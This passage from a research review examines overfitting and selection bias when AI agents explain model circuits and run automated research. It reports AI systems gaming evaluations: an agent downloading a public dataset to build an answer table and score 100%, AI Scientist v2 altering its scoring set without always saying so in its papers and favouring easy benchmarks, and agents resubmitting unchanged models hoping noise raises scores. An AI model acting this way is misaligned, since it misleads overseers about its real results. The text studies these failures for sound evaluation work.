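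The agent never saw its score, so these failures are not overfitting to a score. Some came from misreading good data. One function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around $x=5.7$. The agent tested every whole number from -50 to 50, saw 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, and reported that the fall lay between -6 and 0. Its code is wrong around the fall, which is the interesting part of the function, but it would still pass because it matches the function over the rest of the range, leaving a normalised error of only about 0.04.

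Other failures came from testing uninformative inputs. On the concept functions, GPT-4 scored 56% when it had to find informative words by itself and 89% when it was given ten example words, whether or not it also ran experiments. The ten words included two that fit the concept, which is a large hint. Without that hint, the agent tended to begin with words such as "apple" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to spiders. On factual relations, adding experiments to the examples raised GPT-4's score from 74% to 92%.

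Constructed functions leave out much of what makes real components hard to explain. Each one has a short, true description by design, while a real neuron may have none. A constructed function will not behave differently in novels and in Wikipedia unless its designer built in that difference. It also has no surrounding network, so nobody can test what it contributes to a model's output. A good score on *FIND* is evidence that an agent can run sensible experiments, but it gives no estimate of how often the agent would be wrong about a real model.

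### An agent that explains published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tested an agent on real circuits that other researchers had already analysed. Each published analysis lists the circuit's components and groups them by role.

| Task | What the language model has to predict | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "Mary", after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
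| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | A later year, after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | "O", after "Chief Executive Officer" and "CE" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | The colour of one object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

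In the IOI circuit, for example, "name mover" heads copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, and "S-inhibition" heads steer the name movers away from the name that occurs twice.

The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, analyses one component at a time. It has tools to show which words a head attends to, to convert a component's output into next-word probabilities, and to replace that output with its value on another prompt and measure how the prediction changes. It starts with 20 prompts and some initial results. In each cycle it interprets the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses, and designs experiments to decide between them, often on prompts it writes itself. For one IOI head, it replaced "gave" with "talked" and "listened" to test whether the head depends on a verb of giving. The agent averaged 4.5 cycles and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups components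 that have similar explanations.

The one-shot system uses the same language model and tools but receives only a fixed set of experimental results for ten prompts.

Three measures compare the results with the published analyses. For the first two, a GPT-5 judge matches each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose individual explanation the judge matches to the right published group.
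- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the explanation of each group that Claude formed. If those groups are $K_1,\dots,K_m$, $y(c)$ is the published group of component $c$, and $\hat y(c)$ is the judge's match, it equals

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|K_j|}\sum_{c\in K_j}\mathbf 1\left[\hat y(c)=y(c)\right].$$

- Component assignment accuracy ignores the wording and needs no judge. It pairs Claude's groups with the published ones in whatever way gives the most agreement, and counts the share of components that end up in matching groups.

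Both systems did fairly well on the six tasks. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, and its additional experiments brought no consistent gain on any of the three measures.

Some of the agreement with the published analyses was easy to achieve. In the greater-than circuit, the four MLP layers form one group and the eight attention heads form the other, so sorting components by type gives a perfect assignment. The researchers also told Claude the word position at which each component acts and grouped the components at each position separately. Components in the same published group usually act at the same position, so this settled part of the grouping in advance.

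The comparison may also underestimate the agent. It tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentences, which the one-shot system could not do. But the scores are based only on agreement with published labels, which came from a single kind of prompt.

### Errors in the published answers

Some of the agent's disagreements with published analyses raise doubts about the analyses themselves. One published analysis describes a head in Pythia-160M as a "previous token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently find this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of ordinary text from the Pile, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may still be right for IOI sentences, since the check used other text. It would then describe the head's behaviour on one narrow set of prompts,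 much like the song-lyrics explanation of a BERT neuron.

The entity-tracking analysis describes 40 heads as fetching the correct object. On 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object less than half the time, and one of them only 2% of the time. With several objects in each prompt, 30% or 40% may still be well above chance, so many of these heads probably help to some degree. But a system that gave one of the weaker heads a different label would lose marks, even though its label might be better than the official one.

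### Answers the model already knew

Claude had also seen at least one of the answers before. Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. The response they print puts 16 of the 18 heads, identified by layer and head number, in the correct groups. It omits the other two and lists one head a second time in a wrong group. Copying this response would have given near-perfect results.

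The memorization was hard to notice in the agent's work because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and gave imperfect explanations. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. The agent's final explanation of head 9 in layer 9 begins by naming the head. If the judge received such numbers, it could have matched some explanations to the known answers without considering what the explanations claimed.

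On entity tracking, Claude reported that it did not know the published circuit, but it guessed a similar mechanism. A capable model can often work out from the task alone what roles a circuit must contain, especially when only a few roles are plausible.

To find out whether Claude relied on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results. They shuffled the numbers in each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

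$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{original result}+\alpha\times\text{shuffled result}.$$

At a noise level $\alpha$ of 0 the agent receives the true results, and at 1 it receives only shuffled ones. For both the agent and the one-shot system, accuracy on the IOI circuit barely changed until $\alpha$ reached about 0.7. It then fell substantially, so memory alone cannot account for their performance.

The flat stretch below 0.7 is harder to interpret. Claude may have been relying on memory, or the pattern may have survived the noise. In one prompt, a name mover gave 0.87 of its attention to the recipient. At a noise level of 0.7, the recipient would keep at least 0.26, while a random word would get about 0.61. In a single prompt, that larger value is misleading. But if the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the larger value falls on different words while the recipient always stands out a little,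 and ten prompts might be enough to see this.

The drop above 0.7 doesn't rule out memorization either, since false results can lead a model to abandon an answer it remembers. A better test would renumber the heads before the agent sees them. An agent that relied on memory would then describe the published role of the wrong head, while the change wouldn't affect one that relied on experiments.

### Circuits that no model could have memorized

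Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 artificial circuits from *InterpBench* (2024) and left out IOI because models may have memorized it. A compiler turns a short program, such as one that counts a letter, into a transformer, and researchers train a second, more natural transformer to perform the same steps in the same components. The program then gives the true role of each component.

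The HyVE agent observes a component, proposes a role and tests it with an intervention, with up to three attempts. It chose the correct role label from five options for up to 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. It also described the whole task correctly for up to 83% of circuits.

Feedback from experiments helped more here than it did on the published circuits. When the researchers removed the testing stage, correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They fell by three points with GPT-5.4 and one point with Qwen, which could easily be chance with 84 circuits. On the published circuits, memory and good guesses may have raised both of Haklay and colleagues' systems to a similar level, hiding any benefit from experiments. This is only a conjecture, because the two studies also used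 different agents and language models.

An agent could still guess the task even when the circuits were artificial. Khan and colleagues gave 31 such circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the task correctly in 77% of cases, the same rate as HyVE. But it intervened on the model for only 15 circuits, and for four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

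Success on artificial circuits did not reliably carry over to a real one. The researchers also used a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. This circuit was published after the reported training cutoffs of the language models being tested. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten role descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, although Gemini's descriptions had scored highest on the artificial circuits. The sample is only ten components from one circuit, but Gemini's drop relative to the other models is large.

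### Swapping weights between heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. A head has two sets of weights, one that determines where it attends (KQ) and one that determines what it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each set separately between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ and compare the model's next-word probabilities before and after, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. The distance between the heads is

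$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\frac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right),$$

measured on 40 examples of the task.

These distances show whether a grouping puts similar heads together. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads of the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

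which is close to 1 if the head is much more like its own group and negative if it resembles another group more. The score of a grouping is the average over all its heads.

| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | -0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | -0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | -0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
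| Acronyms | -0.18 | 0.16 | -0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | -0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | -0.24 | 0.17 | -0.13 | -0.09 | -0.09 | -0.08 |

The Greater-than task is missing because all its attention heads belong to one published group, and a silhouette score requires at least two. The average groupings from both systems beat random ones on every task, though part of that advantage may come from the word positions that the researchers supplied. A baseline that grouped heads by position alone would show how much of the advantage comes from those positions.

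### Choosing the best of fifteen runs

Looking only at the best run would make the agent seem better than the experts on the acronym task. Its mean score was -0.02, well below the experts' 0.16, but its best run scored 0.30. Each system produced 15 groupings per task, and the agent's scores on this task had a spread of 0.17. The best of 15 independent draws from a normal distribution with that mean and spread would average about 0.28. The one-shot system's best run also scored 0.30, so the agent's high score is not evidence that its extra experiments helped.

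Haklay and colleagues suggest that users could run a system several times and keep the grouping with the best silhouette. This has some support on four of the five tasks, where groupings with higher silhouettes also tended to agree better with the experts. The rank correlation was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for the other three. For IOI in Pythia-160M it was 0.03, so the silhouette would not have helped users choose. All these correlations are less certain than they would be with 15 independent runs, because the 15 groupings come from only three sets of component explanations, grouped five times each.

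Once a user has chosen a run this way, its silhouette is part of the search and no longer an independent check. Measuring the same grouping on 40 new examples would remove any luck in the original examples, but the result might hardly change, because the distances are properties of the model and the grouping is fixed. The larger risk is that the grouping has a high silhouette for reasons unrelated to whether its explanation is correct. The eight acronym heads can form at most 4,140 groupings, so a computer could try them all and find the highest silhouette without explaining anything. The silhouette also doesn't depend on the wording of the explanation, so a perfect grouping could come with a false description of every group.

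The chosen run therefore needs a different kind of test, such as using its descriptions to predict how new interventions will change the output. Selecting the best run also helps only if the runs differ. On entity tracking, the agent's scores had a spread of just 0.02, and even its best run scored far below the experts.

### A few tasks as a scoring set for a whole field

Many research groups check their methods against the same published circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes IOI as the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and uses its published heads to validate six algorithms. *IBCircuit* (2026) chose IOI and greater-than because earlier work had used them, and *S^3martCirc* (2026) compares methods by the share of the IOI circuit they recover. These choices are sensible because they make results comparable. But researchers whose method misses a known head can adjust it until it finds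 that head, and they are less likely to publish a method that fails on the standard example. Over many papers, this amounts to a propose-score-refine loop that scores methods on a few circuits, and no one has a record of all the attempts.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses separate discovery, validation and test sets for IOI, with more than 10,000 sentences in the test set. This protects against overfitting to particular sentences, but showing that a method works on circuits in general requires more circuits, not more prompts. If a method's accuracy varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over six tasks has a standard error of about six points, however many prompts each task has. If 20 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 11 points better than it is. The overestimate would be somewhat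 smaller if the methods were similar.

A match with a well-known circuit can still be informative. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that its method did not use IOI as a target, yet six of the seven heads it linked specifically to IOI belong to the published 26-head circuit. Seven heads picked at random from GPT-2 small's 144 would match the circuit this well about once in 8,000 attempts. The result is good evidence that the method finds something real in this circuit, but weak evidence about its accuracy on other circuits.

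Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured how far gains on one task carry over to others. They trained small language models to follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. An agent then predicted each model's decisions on new inputs from ten examples and the output of an interpretability tool. Claude Code tried 78 variants of this agent over about 25 hours, scoring them only on car-purchase models. The final variant beat the best existing tool's accuracy by 2.0 points on car purchases, 1.4 on other scenarios, and 0.8 on models trained to give misleading explanations of their decisions. This decline could be due to overfitting to the car-purchase task or to chance, since each accuracy has a margin of error of at least two points. Zhong and colleagues also checked the other scenarios after each improvement, so those scenarios are a clean test only if the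 results did not affect which variant they kept.

Memorization can also inflate scores on well-known tasks. Because the model learned the answer in training, before the search began, a single attempt benefits as much as a hundred, whereas adaptive overfitting tends to grow with the number of attempts. New prompts can often expose adaptive overfitting, but a memorized explanation may be correct and hold up on any number of them. The score still overstates the system's ability to explain a circuit that nobody has described. Detecting memorization requires a circuit whose answer the model has never seen.

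## Measurements from machine-learning benchmarks and automated research

Hardly any of the interpretability studies above compare an explanation's score during the search with its score on new examples of the same kind. Machine learning has much better evidence, because researchers have scored models on the same public test sets for years and some have rechecked the results on new data. More recently, researchers have run similar checks on AI agents that search for better models on their own.

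### Test sets that people reused

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by following the original procedures. According to a summary in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), models were noticeably less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. This is evidence against adaptive overfitting as the main cause of the drop, because if years of tuning had fitted models to the old test images, the latest gains should have shrunk or disappeared on the new ones. A drop that affects older and newer models alike more likely means that the new images are somewhat harder.

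*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, covers 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples belong to each part, and they see only their public scores until the competition ends. The private part therefore serves as a held-out set, and the difference between a submission's two scores estimates how much it has overfitted the public part.

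The researchers looked most closely at 34 competitions that Kaggle scored by accuracy. In 33 of them, public and private accuracy rose together and stayed close to equal. In the other, the organisers confirmed a problem with how they had divided the data. The researchers then compared scores for just the top tenth of submissions, which had the most opportunity to fit the public examples. In one of the four most popular competitions, these submissions had public scores about one percentage point too high. In another, private scores were slightly higher than public ones.

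A stricter test calculated how often a random division of the data would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Large differences were more common than expected by chance. The excess was greatest among the top submissions and smallest among each team's first submission, as adaptive overfitting would produce. However, the test assumes that submissions are unrelated, and with hundreds of thousands of examples even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Some overfitting probably occurred, but it was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

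These test sets were so large that selection bias alone would have been hard to detect. The most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public examples. If every submission had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the best public score would be only about 0.4 percentage points too high. Deliberate use of the feedback could have inflated scores much more. With that many submissions, a single participant running the majority-vote attack could have scored about 62% on random yes-or-no labels. The small gaps are therefore evidence about how people use scores, as well as about the size of the data.

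Exceptions occur where data are scarce or people try to exploit the ranking. Two competitions had larger gaps among their top submissions. One had only 90 public examples, and the other had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from just seven people. In a competition on Higgs boson data, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, who found that overfitting was also common in automated searches over training settings. It was usually mild, but sometimes the search selected settings that did worse than the defaults.

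### Noise and reuse in research agents

*MLE-bench* (2024) tests research agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions and awards medals by comparing their submissions with the human entries. It uses the private rankings because Kaggle submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. Research agents can try far more solutions than a typical Kaggle participant. An agent usually sets aside some of the training data for validation and submits the solution with the best validation score.

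Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested how choosing the final submission by its validation score affects medal rates. According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Meta, choosing by test score instead raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. That is an upper limit on what better validation could achieve, because when a submission is chosen by its test score, part of that score comes from luck on the test set. Choosing this way would win extra medals even if all the candidates were equally good.

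Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to close the gap with a new agent, AIRA₂. It keeps a population of solutions, and language-model agents on eight GPUs modify one solution or combine two. Before the search begins, the researchers divide the labelled data once:

- 80% for training, which the agents can see
- 10% for scoring solutions during the search
- 10% for choosing the final submission after the search has ended.

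A separate process computes the scores. Agents receive a single number for each solution and never see the labels used to compute it. All solutions in all runs use the same data split.

To measure the effect, the researchers ran a version in which agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores, as in earlier systems. They ran both versions three times on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions. The table gives the mean percentile rank on the private rankings, where 100 means first place. The standard errors are between three and five points.

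| Version of AIRA₂ | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Independent attempts, best one kept | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

With self-reported scores, the agent stopped improving after the first day. Earlier researchers blamed overfitting for similar results, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame noise in the evaluation. The comparison in the table can't show which explanation is right, because the two versions differ in several ways, including who computes the score and whether every solution is tested on the same examples.

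A second comparison better isolates the effect of reusing data. The researchers also chose the final submission by its score on the search data, which had guided the agents throughout. These submissions did almost as well on the private test set as those chosen on data held out from the search, and they kept improving for the full 72 hours. If the agents had been fitting the search examples, test performance should eventually have fallen. Reusing the search data therefore did little harm here, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

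AIRA₂'s distinction between noise and overfitting does not rule out selection bias, because noise causes selection bias when an agent keeps the best score. If each solution has its own random split, the winner will often be the one with the easiest split. A shared split removes this advantage, as in the earlier formula for correlated scores. The same reasoning applies to interpretability. InterpAgent seems to have scored different explanations of one feature on different prompts, which resembles the version of AIRA₂ that stopped improving.

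The last row of the table gives a comparison that most interpretability studies lack. In this version, agents started from scratch on each attempt, and the system kept the best result, using the same eight GPUs. Building on earlier solutions added about 8 points after 24 hours and 11 after 72, measured on data that neither version had used. The standard error of such a difference is about five points if the two results are independent, so the 72-hour gain is more convincing. Feedback can therefore add something beyond extra attempts when the score is reliable and the solutions are long programs that agents can improve piece by piece, but an explanation of a few words gives them less to build on.

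Hiding the labels did not protect tasks whose answers were available elsewhere. AIRA₂ beat the best published result on 11 of the 20 research tasks in AIRS-Bench, but when the researchers read the code, they found problems with five of those 11 results. On a set of questions about financial reports, for example, the agent downloaded the original dataset, built a table of the correct answers and scored 100%. A fresh sample from that public dataset would not have exposed the problem, just as new prompts would not expose an agent that remembers a published circuit.

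### Why short recipes leave little room for overfitting

Bertran and colleagues offer an explanation for why reusing test sets does so little harm. A short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size, is often enough to specify a successful machine-learning method. A short list can't contain much information about particular test examples, however many scores the researcher saw while writing it.

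The test used three agents, all running Claude Opus. An explorer searches for a good model and receives a validation score for each attempt. A compressor reads the record of the search and describes the best strategy in at most $B$ tokens. A reproducer, which has never seen the validation data or the explorer's code, trains a new model from that description and the training data.

The earlier bound for explanations of limited length also works for these descriptions. With a vocabulary $V$, there are at most $|V|^{B+1}$ of them, and each leads to one model once the training data and random choices are fixed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reproducer's validation error differs from its true error by no more than

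$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln|V|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a 5% failure probability, the margin is 19 points for 5,000 examples and 6 points for 50,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this is loose.

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the bound. They covered eight datasets, including income prediction, image classification, language modelling and image generation. The explorer's scores on validation and held-out data stayed close together over as many as several hundred attempts. Each time the explorer set a new record, the researchers had the compressor describe the strategy and the reproducer try it. With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, for 38 of 41 records. With an empty description, it did only about as well as the explorer's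 first attempt, so the descriptions did contain useful information. One strategy for training a small language model involved about 30 non-default choices, yet 16 tokens were enough to reproduce its performance, although performance fell sharply at eight tokens.

With its 5% tolerance, the reproduction test can rule out severe overfitting but not the mild kind found on Kaggle. For a model with 94% accuracy, the tolerance allows a loss of almost five points, while selection bias with 5,000 validation examples would probably be about one point. The close agreement between validation and held-out scores is better evidence about mild overfitting.

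In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. This is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder. The researchers fixed a limit of 50 attempts and seven records in advance. The first attempt always sets a record, so the $j$th record can come about in at most $N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}$ ways. Dividing the 5% failure probability equally among the seven records gives the margin

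$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2N_j\cdot 7/0.05\right)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 examples, the bound is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. If the explorer had seen the exact score after each of the 50 attempts, the general bound for adaptive hypotheses would be about 21 points. On all eight datasets, the explorer did at least as well on held-out data with the restriction as with full scores. The agents seem to choose between strategies whose results differ enough that the exact score adds little.

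If the argument is right, overfitted results should fail to reproduce. To test this, the researchers gave the explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise their validation scores by any means. On several datasets they also shrank the validation set (CIFAR-10's went from 5,000 images to 200) or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Reproducers given 128 tokens failed to match any of these 38 and 6 of the other 64.

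This is a good way to detect an agent that trains on its validation data. It is less informative about subtle overfitting, because the reproducers had no access to the data the explorers exploited and could hardly have done the same.

The argument fails in several situations, some of which Bertran and colleagues point out themselves:

- The language model may have seen the validation data during its own training. Information can then reach the new model without passing through the description.
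- The limits on tokens, attempts and records have to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Choosing them afterwards to get a narrow margin invalidates the bound.
- The guarantee for short descriptions covers the reproducer's model. The explorer's own model could still have overfitted, even if a simpler copy does nearly as well.
- The validation set has to be large compared with the description. A yes-or-no label is one bit of information, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits. Three tokens could in principle encode the labels of 40 examples, while 50,000 labels would need about 3,200 tokens.

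The last point matters most for explanations of model components. No judge could decode the labels from a three-token code, and ordinary English carries far less information per token than such a code. But an explanation of 20 or 30 tokens can still include several clauses that each correct the predicted labels for one or two of 40 excerpts.

### How AI scientist systems choose which result to report

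Unlike the agents in the previous experiment, systems that write whole research papers can sometimes see held-out scores. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, use test results to decide which experiment to build on or report.

The researchers invented a task, learning a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that no language model could have seen it before. Each system carried out complete research projects, with 5,000 validation and 10,000 test examples. From each of 20 projects per system, the researchers took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They made a second version of each group by reversing the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each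 system chose from each version of each group ten times, for 200 choices per condition.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original results | Agent Laboratory, test results reversed | AI Scientist v2, original results | AI Scientist v2, test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
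| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results almost half the time in one condition and never in the other. A system that ignored test results would have chosen the same experiments in both. Agent Laboratory's choices also changed, but less. Repeated choices from the same project are not independent, so the reported significance tests probably overstate the evidence, but the shift for The AI Scientist v2 is far too large for this to matter.

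In real projects, test and validation results rarely contradict each other so completely. The percentages therefore measure how much weight the systems give to test results, not how often they would report a bad method. Selecting by test results would also inflate the reported accuracy only slightly at this scale. Choosing the best of five equally good models by accuracy on 10,000 examples would overstate a true accuracy of 70% by about half a percentage point, compared with about 11 points on 25 excerpts.

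A held-out set does not protect against overfitting if the procedure that picks the winning candidate can read the held-out results. In an interpretability loop, a developer could easily create this problem by storing held-out scores in the same log that the agent reads when writing its final explanation.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that no legitimate method should score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported accuracies of 97% or higher in 4 of 20 runs. The researchers found no sign that it had trained on the test data. In these runs it had changed the scoring set by using a subset of the data or generating its own, and the final papers sometimes did not mention this.

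The AI Scientist v2 also favoured easy benchmarks when it could see earlier results. It chose 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the researchers left those results out. Here the system was selecting among datasets rather than hypotheses, and a held-out sample from the chosen dataset would not reveal this.

### Testing alignment methods outside the search

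*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most thorough outside tests. Its agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that reduce a particular fault in a small language model, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Five agents work on each of ten faults for up to 48 hours. They can see one another's methods and scores, but not the test examples.

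Three to five benchmarks guide each search. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculate how much of the possible improvement a method achieves,

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},$$

and the agents maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method fails to improve even one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so a large gain on one benchmark cannot make up for no gain on another. The benchmarks for each fault also differ in kind. Those for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, use three separate types of attack.

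Outside the search, the researchers tested the methods in three ways:

1. They scored the highest-ranked method for each fault on another benchmark, which the agents didn't know about. It beat the untrained model for all ten faults. If the methods were useless and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,000 times.
2. They took the leading methods, chose the one that did best on this extra benchmark, and tested it with Petri, a tool that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length.
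3. They applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the improvements persisted.

Chen and colleagues treat the extra benchmark as a validation set because they used it to choose a method, and Petri as the final test because they selected nothing by its scores. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and Petri scores guided the search. The best solution reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was no longer an independent test, so selection bias may have raised the 65%.

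These checks are strong evidence that the methods work, but they do not measure how much the search inflated its scores. The extra benchmark and Petri measure different things from the original benchmarks, so a lower score on either would not be a generalization gap in the narrow sense. Chen and colleagues note that their best score is too high because it is the highest of about 150. This bias affects their comparison with human researchers, whose best ideas scored lower on all seven faults for which they submitted ideas. The human researchers contributed only 30 ideas and could not revise them after seeing results.

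A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that noise would raise its score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three in its search, and none became a reported method. The interpretability agent that rephrased its explanation 45 times did something similar, but a rephrasing looks like a new hypothesis and is harder to flag.

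Searches guided by a single benchmark did not produce methods that generalized. This suggests that several different scoring tasks can protect against overfitting better than more examples of one task. Interpretability researchers could apply this by requiring a hypothesis-generation loop to improve detection, fuzzing and predictions about the model's output together. These measures would protect less if the same LLM judge computed all of them.

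### Which findings carry over to interpretability

The largest difference between these experiments and interpretability is the size of the scoring set. Apart from the deliberate stress tests, the classification experiments with research agents above used at least 5,000 validation examples, while many interpretability explanations are scored on fewer than 100. The following table uses the earlier example of 100 independent candidates, each with a true accuracy of 70%. The last column gives the margin of error after seven records in at most 50 attempts, for a search where the only feedback is whether each attempt set a record.

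| Number of examples | Where this size occurs | Best of 100 is too high by | Margin with record-only feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Crosscoder explanations | 21 points | 66 points |
| 100 | Paulo and colleagues' cost estimate | 11 points | 33 points |
| 5,000 | CIFAR-10 validation set | 1.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 50,000 | Income prediction validation set | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle therefore do not carry over to scoring sets of a few dozen excerpts. The closest match on Kaggle, the competition with 90 public examples, is one of the outliers. Record-only feedback still limits what a proposer can learn, but with so few excerpts it can't guarantee a useful margin. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

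Feedback in interpretability also tends to be more detailed. Bertran and colleagues' explorers did not overfit when they received only scores, but overfit readily when they could read the validation examples. A loop that shows the proposer its misclassified excerpts falls between these conditions, because the proposer can see the examples but can only write a phrase, not train a model on them.

Fresh data, however, are much easier to get in interpretability. Rebuilding the ImageNet test set required people to collect and label new photographs. To get new excerpts for a feature, researchers only have to run more text through the network, which also supplies the correct activations. Scoring them is cheap at the prices Paulo and colleagues reported. Rare features require more text. If a feature is active once in a million tokens, finding 100 active excerpts takes about 100 million tokens. New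 circuits with known answers are even harder to get, because people have to build them or work them out by hand.

Benchmarks such as ImageNet have a correct label for every example, and their stated goal is higher accuracy on new examples. Activations also have definite values, so a held-out test can show whether an explanation predicts them, but not that a good short explanation exists or that predicting activations is enough to understand what a component does. To support claims about a component's role, researchers need interventions or circuits whose function is already known.

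LLM judges add a source of error that most of the machine-learning results did not have, and testing on new excerpts does not remove it. Chen and colleagues also used LLM judges in some of their benchmarks, and they addressed this by testing the winning methods with a different kind of evaluation. That approach carries over well to interpretability, where an explanation chosen by detection scores could be tested on how well it predicts the effect of changing the component.

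A research agent typically makes hundreds of attempts at one task, while an interpretability project may make five attempts at each of 100,000 features. With fewer attempts, each search has less selection bias, but picking the best explanations across the whole project reintroduces it. Suppose the explanations for all 307,200 of OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons had a true accuracy of 70%, and a judge tested each on 25 excerpts. About 41 would get a perfect score by chance.

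Running many searches makes overfitting easier to measure. In a single Kaggle competition, overfitting is hard to distinguish from luck, but a project with thousands of features can re-score a random sample of its final explanations on new excerpts and average the changes in score. A few hundred features would be enough, as in the earlier calculation for comparing two methods.

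## Audits of search histories

Testing an explanation on new excerpts shows how far its score falls, but not which steps of the search inflated it. To find those steps, a person or language model needs to audit the search history.

### What a search history has to contain

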